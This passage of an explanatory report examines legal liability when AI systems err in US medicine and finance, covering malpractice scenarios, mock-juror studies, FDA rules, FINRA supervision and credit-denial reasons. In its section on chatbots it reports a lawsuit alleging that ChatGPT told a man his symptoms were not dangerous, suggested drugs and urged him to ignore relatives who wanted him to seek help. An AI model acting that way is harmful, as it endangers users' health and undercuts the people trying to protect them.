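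The AI's error injures the patient in outcomes 3 and 7. In outcome 7, the patient can sue the doctor for departing from normal practice. In outcome 3, she probably can't, because the doctor's colleagues would have done the same thing, so the required conduct element is not met. But the doctor would probably have given 900 mg without the software too, so the patient has not lost a claim because of the AI.

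A new gap would open if following the AI became normal practice. The doctor in outcome 7 would then have met the standard of care, and the patient would lose her claim against the doctor even though the software had recommended a harmful dose. Outcome 6 would probably change more slowly. Many courts protect a doctor who follows a method that a respectable minority of the profession still uses, so a doctor could keep giving the older dose for some time after most colleagues had switched. The change will probably come one specialty at a time, as medical societies recommend particular tools and doctors adopt them.

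Hospital liability could fill part of this gap. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence, and courts sometimes extend this to independent doctors whom a hospital presents as its own. But this liability applies only if the doctor was negligent. A hospital also has its own duty to choose competent staff, and a patient could argue that it must choose software with similar care.

*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico case about defective jaw implants, shows why a court might hesitate to hold a hospital responsible for a product's safety. The appeals court refused to make the hospital automatically liable for an implant the doctor had chosen, and left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implant's safety. The court worried that hospitals would spend heavily to repeat the FDA's work with much less data. This concern is weaker for AI, because the FDA never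 reviews some of the software and a hospital can test a tool on its own patients' records.

### The double bind

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" in which US malpractice law holds doctors responsible whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful advice. The eight outcomes support only the first half of this claim. A doctor who follows bad advice to give 4,500 mg is probably liable, but one who ignores good advice and gives the standard dose is probably safe. The second doctor would also be liable if normal practice changed, or if jurors blamed the doctor for ignoring the computer regardless of expert testimony.

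Doctors may still act on a fear of liability. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about a hypothetical AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians said that uncertainty about their liability would lead them to avoid its output. The sample is too small to show how common this reaction is, and people do not always use a real tool the way they predict in an interview.

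Wei and colleagues expect the opposite reaction. They consider a tool that gives a diagnosis without explaining it and is right with probability *p*. A doctor who disagrees with a correct tool bears the full cost of liability, *L*. A doctor who agrees with a wrong tool can argue that its advice made her decision reasonable, or blame the manufacturer, so she bears only a share of the cost, *S*. Her expected costs are:

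agreeing: (1 − *p*) × *S*

disagreeing: *p* × *L*

Agreeing is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *L*). If the doctor's share is half the full cost, the threshold is one third. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would then agree even with a tool that was wrong 60% of the time. Wei and colleagues doubt that regulators would certify such a poor tool, but the incentive to agree grows as the tool becomes more accurate. They warn of a new kind of *defensive medicine*, in which doctors make choices to avoid lawsuits rather than to help patients. They propose software that explains its conclusions well enough for a doctor to challenge them.

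The model depends on the assumption that a doctor who overrides correct advice is fully liable. In Price and colleagues' analysis, that is true in outcome 2 but not in outcome 6, where the doctor overrides the software to follow standard care. The model also leaves out what the doctor learns from examining the patient. Whether the law pushes doctors towards or away from the software therefore depends heavily on how juries treat a doctor who overrides it.

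### Experiments with mock jurors

Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 on a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each person read one version of the chemotherapy story, in which the AI recommended either the standard or the unusual dose and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, from 1 to 7, with higher ratings favouring the doctor. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after removing people who failed comprehension checks and a few others.

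Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinion often decides a case. These are the average ratings:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
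|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

American participants judged doctors more favourably for giving standard care and for following the AI's recommendation. They judged a doctor most harshly when she rejected a recommendation of standard care, because she had done neither. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they judged her no more favourably for rejecting it than for accepting it, although the traditional rule would protect her for giving standard care.

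The 2020 ratings also give a rough measure of the double bind. In two versions the doctor gave 900 mg and the patient came to harm. Participants rated her decision 5.77 if the AI had agreed with her and 4.55 if it had recommended the other dose. By 2023 the difference among Americans had shrunk from 1.22 points to 0.42. Ratings stayed above the middle of the scale in almost every version, so most participants did not regard any of these decisions as clearly unreasonable.

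Tacconelli and colleagues describe ratings for accepting and rejecting the unusual dose as statistically equivalent. Their test rules out only a difference of more than half a standard deviation, so there could still be a smaller effect that matters in a close case. The German physicians seemed to give the AI's advice more weight than the public did, but there were few of them.

The participants also had an easier task than a real jury, since they heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate. Because the patient was always harmed, any advice the doctor rejected had turned out to be right, so a low rating may partly reflect hindsight.

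Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About half sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed it. That share rose to 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. In a second case, about a missed cancer, 65.2% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 63.5% when the AI had also missed the cancer and 78.7% when it had found it. The AI's findings hurt the radiologist's defence when it had found what he missed, and gave him little protection when it had missed the same thing.

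Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI tool was wrong. When the AI had caught a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, only 48.8% of jurors sided with the patient after being told that half of the tool's alarms were false. When both had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the tool's "all clear" results were wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third. A doctor's defence may therefore depend on error rates that only the manufacturer or the hospital has measured.

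Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also seems to affect jurors' decisions. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 participants acting as jurors, again about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with it. Jurors sided with the patient in 75% of cases after a single reading and 53% after two, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

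A hospital could thus reduce its doctors' legal risk by requiring them to read each scan before they see the software's result. The research that Wei and colleagues cite suggests that reading the scan first also helps radiologists think independently. But it takes more time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for buying the software.

### Errors that injure nobody

When the AI is wrong but the doctor overrides it and the patient recovers (outcomes 4 and 8), there is no malpractice claim because nobody has suffered damage. Yet the software may give the same bad advice to the next doctor, who may follow it. It is unsettled whether the doctor who caught the error has a duty to warn anyone.

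Federal rules on device reporting cover only some medical errors made with AI. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if repeated. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Individual doctors and private doctors' offices may report problems but have no duty to. None of these duties applies to software that does not count as a device.

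In a near miss, the duty rules fall short in what triggers them and whom they cover. A hospital can fill the gap by requiring staff to report wrong AI advice, and a purchase contract can require the vendor to tell other customers about it. Price and colleagues want professional organisations to evaluate medical algorithms, and reports of near misses would give them much better evidence for doing so.

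### Software the FDA does not review

The FDA regulates medical devices, including software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some *clinical decision support* software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients, out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

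1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and does not replace or direct her judgment.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

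Under the fourth condition, the doctor replaces the FDA as the safeguard. The agency recommends that developers explain in plain language what data they used, how they tested the software and how the recommendation applies to the patient. It treats software for urgent decisions as failing this condition because the doctor has too little time to check. It also warns of automation bias. But the condition requires only that a doctor be able to review the advice. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could see the mammograms themselves, but wrong AI suggestions still misled many of them.

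The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* identifies the main change as the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still says such software fails the third condition, because it gives the doctor no options. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

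The new guidance also stopped treating urgency as a reason to fail the third condition, as another article in the National Law Review points out. This makes little practical difference, since urgent software still fails the fourth. The FDA gives pairs of examples to show where it draws the line:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still intends to regulate |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
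| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicts a heart problem within 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the scan to produce the findings |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

A weakness of the single-recommendation policy is that the software may be wrong about whether only one option is appropriate for a particular patient. If it recommends one antibiotic when another would be safer, the doctor sees no sign that there was an alternative. The developer makes the initial decision about whether its product fits the policy, and the FDA may not look at the product until something has gone wrong.

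Device review does not reach exempt software because nothing triggers a duty to seek it. The doctor's duty of care fills most of the gap. The Act also gives the health secretary a reserve power to remove a software function's exemption if the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Like a court's inherent power, this power can reach a danger the drafters did not foresee. But the secretary must first follow a formal procedure that includes inviting public comment, and removing the exemption does nothing for patients already injured.

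### AI note-taking tools

Many doctors now use *ambient scribes*, AI tools that record a consultation and draft the medical note. A scribe that only writes down what people said makes no recommendation about diagnosis or treatment, so it is probably not a device. If it adds a possible diagnosis that nobody mentioned, the four conditions become relevant. The FDA regulates software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough, so a scribe that analyzed a patient's voice for signs of disease would probably need review too. Hardian Health notes that some of the new examples might affect the use of language models for summaries, and the example about a radiologist's report suggests that the FDA will tolerate a summary that includes a suggested diagnosis.

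A mistake in a note can still injure someone. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the scribe leaves it out, and her doctor signs the note after a quick look. A year later, an emergency doctor checks the record, sees no allergy and gives her penicillin. The emergency doctor may have acted carefully, so the patient's better claim is against the first doctor, who is in a similar position to William Cranford in *Johnson v. Dunn*, who signed motions without checking what someone else had added. The patient would have to show that a competent doctor would have noticed the omission. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong.

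A proposed class action filed in November 2025, one of the first lawsuits about AI scribes, accuses the San Diego hospital group Sharp HealthCare of recording patients without permission. It also alleges that some notes falsely stated that the patient had agreed to be recorded. If that is true, the doctors signed a false statement that they could have recognised, because they took part in the conversation.

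### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

A patient injured by a medical device may have no legal remedy if federal regulators reviewed the device closely. Federal law forbids states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the US Supreme Court has held that an injury lawsuit can amount to such a requirement. Federal law can therefore block the lawsuit, which is called *pre-emption*. Whether it does depends on how the device reached the market.

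The strictest route, *premarket approval*, is mainly for high-risk devices and requires scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter with this approval that ruptured in a patient's coronary artery during heart surgery. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocked the patient's claims that the catheter's design and labelling were unsafe. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements.

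Most devices take an easier route called *510(k)* clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a failed pacemaker, the Supreme Court allowed the patient's claims to proceed because this process examines equivalence more than safety. Almost all AI devices have been cleared through 510(k), and only three had received premarket approval by 2024, so pre-emption has so far protected few AI manufacturers.

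The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the *De Novo* route can also block state claims. This route covers new devices of low or moderate risk that have no equivalent on the market. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a case about a glucose monitor, a federal court in Louisiana held that the route can block such claims. If other courts agree, pre-emption could protect more of the newest AI products.

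Where pre-emption applies, a patient may be able to prove that the software was badly designed and still recover nothing from its manufacturer. She can sue her doctor, because pre-emption does not cover malpractice, but a doctor who reasonably trusted an approved device has a good defence. Pre-emption does not protect manufacturers of unreviewed software, but courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to medical software when a doctor makes the final decision.

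Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations allege in Texas lawsuits that TruDi, a surgical navigation system, misled their surgeons about where their instruments were. Its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning to the system in 2021. According to news reports in early 2026, the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions or injuries since the change, compared with eight in the preceding years. Such reports don't prove that a device caused an injury, and surgeons may have used the system more often after that. The company that now owns Acclarent disputes any link between the AI and the injuries.

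### Chatbots and the licence to practise medicine

State medical boards can discipline a doctor for careless use of AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, their national association, advised in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. But this duty applies only to doctors, and when a patient consults a chatbot directly, there may be no doctor to discipline.

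Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells that had once made him stop mid-sermon. The chatbot at first told him to see a doctor, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. In his lawsuit, Winters alleges that the chatbot later dropped this advice, suggested specific drugs and encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who wanted him to get help. Small (2026) reports in *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* that it told him his symptoms were "not something dangerous". He spent weeks in a recliner before doctors treated him in July 2025 for a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

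Winters sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026 for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine. The lawsuit was reportedly the first of its kind, and no court appears to have ruled on it. His lawyer argues that a physician who gave the same advice would be guilty of malpractice. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026).

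State laws against practising medicine without a licence usually leave enforcement to prosecutors and state agencies. A court hearing a claim of unauthorised practice would also have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its general-purpose chatbot answers a health question. Proving that someone lacked a licence also does not prove that they were negligent. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a patient paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed practitioner still had to show that the treatment was negligent. New York later changed this rule by statute, but the court's reasoning remains influential.

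The negligence claim does not depend on a licence. Winters must show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, that a reasonable company would have designed or tested the product differently, and that earlier treatment would have prevented some of the harm. OpenAI can point to its warnings and argue that he was careless to ignore his family. If the warnings disappeared as the conversation went on, that defence becomes much weaker, because the advice would have seemed most authoritative when he was most ill.

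FDA review may not fill this gap. The FDA treats software that gives patients recommendations about diagnosis or treatment as a device, and the exemption for decision support covers only software for health professionals. But the legal definition of a device depends on what the maker intends the product for, and a company can argue that a general chatbot which tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis has no medical purpose. The same disclaimer that helps OpenAI against Winters may also help keep its product outside FDA review. The agency can look beyond a disclaimer to a company's advertising and conduct, so a firm that promotes its chatbot for health advice runs a greater risk of having it treated as a device. The FDA has also chosen not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk patient software.

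Some states have written new rules. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, as AJMC (2026) notes. The law allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work but forbids companies to offer therapy through AI alone, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI products to use titles or phrases implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. It also gives licensing boards, which could previously act only against their own members, authority over the companies that develop or deploy such products.

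California's rule is narrower than Illinois's because it does not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice without claiming to be a doctor. It would not clearly help someone like Winters, who could have trusted the answer without believing he was talking to a doctor. Other states have turned to consumer-protection law. Texas, for example, began investigating Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 over the marketing of chatbots as mental health tools.

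Utah has given software limited permission to do a doctor's work. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot covers only drugs that a doctor has already prescribed, and excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system handles that class alone. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

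The pilot replaces most of what a licence provides. The agreement with the state defines what the system may do, doctors test its work, and an insurer can pay an injured patient. Utah can also end the arrangement, much as a board can revoke a licence. But 250 reviews are too few to reliably find a rare error. If one in 500 renewals contained a harmful mistake, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 250.

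Companies can also accept responsibility by contract. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that screens for diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries its system causes. This gives injured patients someone to seek compensation from, but only when the company has volunteered to accept liability.

### The case for relying on negligence law

One answer to all these gaps is that ordinary negligence law is enough. Because negligence is a standard, a court can apply it to a doctor, a hospital or a software company without anyone drafting new rules. It also avoids the problem judges met in discovery motions, because the standard of care is not limited to a list of documents and does not require bad faith.

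The experiments give this view some support. Mock jurors considered the software's error rates and whether the radiologist had read the scan himself, both sensible factors in judging care, rather than simply siding with or against the software. Legislators who wrote a detailed rule in 2020 might have imposed a fixed duty to follow or ignore AI advice and soon regretted it.

Courts have had few chances to test the approach. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) found little case law on medical AI, and Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* still describes it as thin in 2026. No US court appears to have published a decision on whether a doctor breached the standard of care by following or rejecting a modern AI system's advice. Many malpractice claims settle, which compensates the patient but gives other doctors no guidance. Sara Gerke,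 who co-wrote the eight scenarios, has continued to warn that unclear liability could slow the safe adoption of AI, according to Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025).

More court decisions would reduce that uncertainty, but negligence law would still compensate only people injured by carelessness. Some AI errors will injure patients even though the doctor, the hospital and the developer all took reasonable care. Medicine also caused such injuries before AI, and society has mostly left patients to bear the losses. The argument for doing more is stronger when thousands of doctors use the same product, because a single undetected fault can injure many patients before anyone has been negligent.

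## Financial duties of supervision, model checking and client care

Much of financial regulation, like the review of medical devices, is meant to prevent harm. Firms must check their advice, staff and software, and regulators can inspect a firm before a customer complains. Many of these duties bind the firm as well as the employee who made the mistake, which makes it harder for the firm to blame a tool.

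### Advice to investors

An *investment adviser* is paid to advise on securities such as shares and bonds, and owes each client a *fiduciary duty* under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, said in 2019 that this duty combines care with loyalty. The adviser must learn about the client's finances and goals, research the investment, and recommend only what is in the client's best interest. She must also disclose conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to consent to them.

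A broker, who carries out trades for customers, owes a narrower duty. Under Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020, a broker who recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer must use reasonable care, disclose costs and conflicts, and not put his own interests first. The duty applies when he makes the recommendation and usually doesn't require him to monitor the account afterwards.

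Suppose an adviser asks a language model to summarise a bond fund. According to the summary, the fund has never lost more than 3% in a year, but it lost 14% in 2022. The adviser believes the summary and recommends the fund to a retired client who can't afford a loss that large. She has still breached her duty of care, and the SEC can penalise her for carelessness. But the client cannot sue her for damages under the Investment Advisers Act, because the Supreme Court ruled out such claims in *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979). Under the Act, the client can only cancel the advisory contract and recover what they paid for the advice. They would need a claim under state law to recover their investment losses.

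The broker's duty covers recommendations, so it may not apply when a broker's chatbot explains bond funds in general terms and the customer then buys one. To decide whether a message is a recommendation, regulators look at whether it amounts to a call to act and how closely it fits the individual customer. Chatbots tailor their answers to the question, which makes those answers easier to treat as recommendations.

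A customer who asks a general-purpose chatbot instead may have no adviser or broker. The Act covers people who are in the business of advising on securities for pay. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover the publisher of an impersonal investment newsletter. A chatbot's answers are more personal than a newsletter's, but its developer can argue that advising on securities is not its business, much as OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a doctor.

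In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on software that steers customers towards whatever earns the firm the most money. Firms that used predictive analytics, including AI, with investors would have had to eliminate or neutralise such conflicts of interest, rather than just disclose them. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others. The older duties remain, and the SEC has used its existing powers against firms with faulty models. Even if adopted, the rule would have done little about the false bond-fund figure, because the adviser's mistake involved no conflict of interest.

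### Supervising staff and messages

Brokers must also supervise their staff under rules made by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees. The main rule, *3110. Supervision*, requires a firm to write supervisory procedures for each type of business and assign every registered employee to a supervisor. A *registered principal*, a manager qualified to supervise, reviews transactions and correspondence and records the review in writing. The firm must inspect its business at least once a year, and it keeps final responsibility for supervision.

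FINRA's supervision rule requires firms to supervise each "associated person", a term FINRA's by-laws largely limit to human beings. A firm therefore doesn't have to assign a supervisor to an AI agent that places trades. The firm must still have procedures for its trading business and review the agent's transactions, which narrows the gap. But several of the rule's safeguards work only on people. A firm can't check an agent's employment history, and an annual compliance meeting would not deter the agent from misconduct.

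A more serious weakness is that the rule requires a "reasonably designed" system, which can still miss errors. FINRA lets firms focus their reviews on higher-risk material instead of examining everything in detail. Suppose a broker's chatbot sends 40,000 messages a month, 20 of them containing an invented fee or return, and a principal reads a random 2%. She has about a 67% chance of seeing none of the 20. The firm may have complied with the rule even though customers received false information.

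FINRA normally requires a principal to approve a written message before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, which the firm can review afterwards. A chatbot writes a new answer for each customer, so it could give thousands of people the same false information in slightly different words without any single message reaching more than 25 of them. Under FINRA's guidance, the category depends on the nature and number of the recipients, which may allow FINRA to treat such answers as one communication. In July 2026, FINRA proposed changes to how firms review retail communications, partly because of AI, according to Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026).

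The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) confirms that FINRA's existing rules apply to generative AI. It says firms may want to consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used, and having people check the results. For AI agents, it says firms may also want to consider limiting what the agents can do and keeping a record of their actions.

Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, acknowledges in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. He adds that his observations create no new requirements, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* also found no formal rule changes. His suggestions could still matter in an enforcement case, because a firm that kept no record of what its agent did would struggle to show that it had supervised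 the agent reasonably.

### Checking banks' models

Banks use mathematical models to set interest rates, detect fraud and estimate how many borrowers will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on checking these models. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

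The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how a careful bank manages its models. The bank keeps a list of them and examines the important ones most closely. It normally checks a model's design and assumptions before using it, and later compares the model's predictions with what happened. Experts with enough independence and authority to demand changes should challenge the work. The bank should also test models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

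If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, comparing predictions with results would reveal the error. The same method works less well on a language model that summarises loan files, because a summary can be mostly right and still leave out the one fact that matters.

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) from the new guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the exclusion. The guidance still covers other AI, including conventional machine-learning models that predict defaults. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

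The guidance is not a duty rule, even for the models it covers, because it has no remedy. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Their general power over unsafe or unsound practices can also reach a generative system that the guidance excludes.

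Bank regulators have been moving to use that power more sparingly. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to define an unsafe or unsound practice mainly by material harm to the bank's finances. An AI error that cost thousands of customers $50 each might not materially harm a large bank's finances, so regulators would need a consumer-protection law to act on it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee cited the risks from AI in asking regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

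Bankers disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving banks to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must still manage the risk, and that the technology may be moving too fast for a fixed framework. In the guidance, the agencies tell banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for excluded systems, which supports the second view, but they give banks little help in deciding which controls are enough.

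On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. OCC (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, and applies the framework mainly to generative and agentic systems. It advises examiners to give more weight to how much harm a system could do and how freely it acts than to its technical sophistication. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

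| System | April guidance | OCC's November framework |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model that predicts defaults | Covered | Not the main focus |
| Language model that summarises loan files | Excluded | Covered |
| AI agent that sends payments | Excluded | Covered |

The framework covers permitted uses, human oversight, testing, vendors and recovery from failures, but it too creates no enforceable standards for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. In April the agencies also promised a public request for information about banks' use of AI, but they do not appear to have published it.

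Inspections have moved faster than the written rules. By June 2026 regulators were asking about AI in routine bank examinations (PYMNTS, 2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have published questions and risk categories for their own examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. An examiner can find a weak system before it fails, which no court can do. But inspections are mostly confidential, so other banks and the public learn little from them. A group of state attorneys general wants Congress to control agentic AI more closely (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

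### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have a much more specific duty when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. An applicant who is refused is entitled to the specific, principal reasons, and these must be the ones the lender actually used. The lender can't just say that she failed its internal standards or scored too low.

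Identifying the main reasons for a credit denial is easy with a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants, then reporting the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. An opaque model may have no separate points to compare.

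Suppose Dana applies for a loan from a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 12%. She has high credit-card balances, irregular bank deposits and a new job. The lender's model puts her risk at 15%. The lender can't see how the model works, but it can change her details and run the model again.

| Details that differ from a typical approved customer | Predicted risk | Decision |
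|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Approve |
| High balances | 9% | Approve |
| Irregular deposits | 5% | Approve |
| New job | 5% | Approve |
| High balances and irregular deposits | 10% | Approve |
| High balances and new job | 10% | Approve |
| Irregular deposits and new job | 13% | Refuse |
| All three (Dana) | 15% | Refuse |

One way to find the main reason is to start with the typical approved customer and add Dana's details one at a time. High balances raise the risk by five points, while irregular deposits and a new job raise it by one point each, so the letter would give her balances as the main reason. The lender could also start with Dana and remove one detail at a time. Removing the high balances lowers her risk by two points, to 13%. Removing either the irregular deposits or the new job lowers it by five, to 10%, so the letter would give those two as the main reasons.

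The second answer is more useful to Dana, because if she received the first letter and paid off her cards, the lender would refuse her again. Both methods measure something real about the model, and it is unclear under Regulation B which one a lender should use. Under the commentary, a lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of the commentary's own methods, but the commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own score.

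The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The lender must give an accurate reason however its software works, which is a stricter requirement than having an officer review each letter.

Suppose a language model drafts Dana's letter and gives low income as the reason, although the lender's model never used her income. The reason is false, so the letter fails the test. But Regulation B excuses an *inadvertent error* if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it and corrects the error once discovered. The official commentary gives a computer malfunction as an example. A lender might argue that an invented reason is a malfunction, but the argument would be weak if nobody had compared the letters with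 the results from the lender's model.

The duty to give reasons can also fail to apply because the lender never refuses an application. A bank's chatbot might wrongly tell a visitor that the bank doesn't lend to freelancers, and she gives up. If the chatbot only gave general information, the bank doesn't owe her a letter giving reasons. If it asked about her finances and then told her she did not qualify, the bank has probably treated her enquiry as an application and must give reasons.

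An applicant can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, but she first has to suspect that the reason she was given is wrong. State attorneys general have also used consumer-protection laws against lenders that use AI. In April 2026, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, but the lender's duty under Regulation B did not change.

### What the programmer knew in *Quoine v. B2C2*

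Under Regulation B, it does not matter whether the lender knew that its stated reason was false. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what knowledge means when computer programs make a contract with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, and B2C2 traded on it using a program that ran without human involvement. If the program could not get enough market data, it used a price its designer had set, ten bitcoins for one ether.

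On 19 April 2017 a mistake by Quoine stopped its software from posting prices taken from other exchanges, and few orders were left in the market. The platform then wrongly classed some customers who had borrowed to trade as having too little collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, roughly 250 times the 12 or so bitcoins it would have received at the normal rate of about 0.04 bitcoins per ether.

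Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Its terms made completed orders irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of *unilateral mistake*, a doctrine that can release a party from a contract if the other side knew of that party's fundamental error.

The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and they did not learn. The majority relied on this determinism in looking to the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether, at any point up to the trades, he had realised that only someone making a mistake would accept the ten-bitcoin price, and had meant to exploit that. The court found no such knowledge, as he had set the price to protect B2C2 if market data failed. B2C2 won its contract claim by four votes to one.

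Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test would work poorly for a trading system that learns from data. If such a system offered a price of ten bitcoins on its own, its developer would have had no belief about that price, so the firm would keep the money in almost every case. Mance's test would still work, because it depends on what people understand when they see the result, but it makes completed trades less certain. Under their rules, US stock markets can cancel clearly erroneous trades without asking what anyone knew, mainly by comparing the price with a reference price. Those rules suit trading programs whether or not they learn from data, and they work because their drafters could foresee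 and measure this type of error.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

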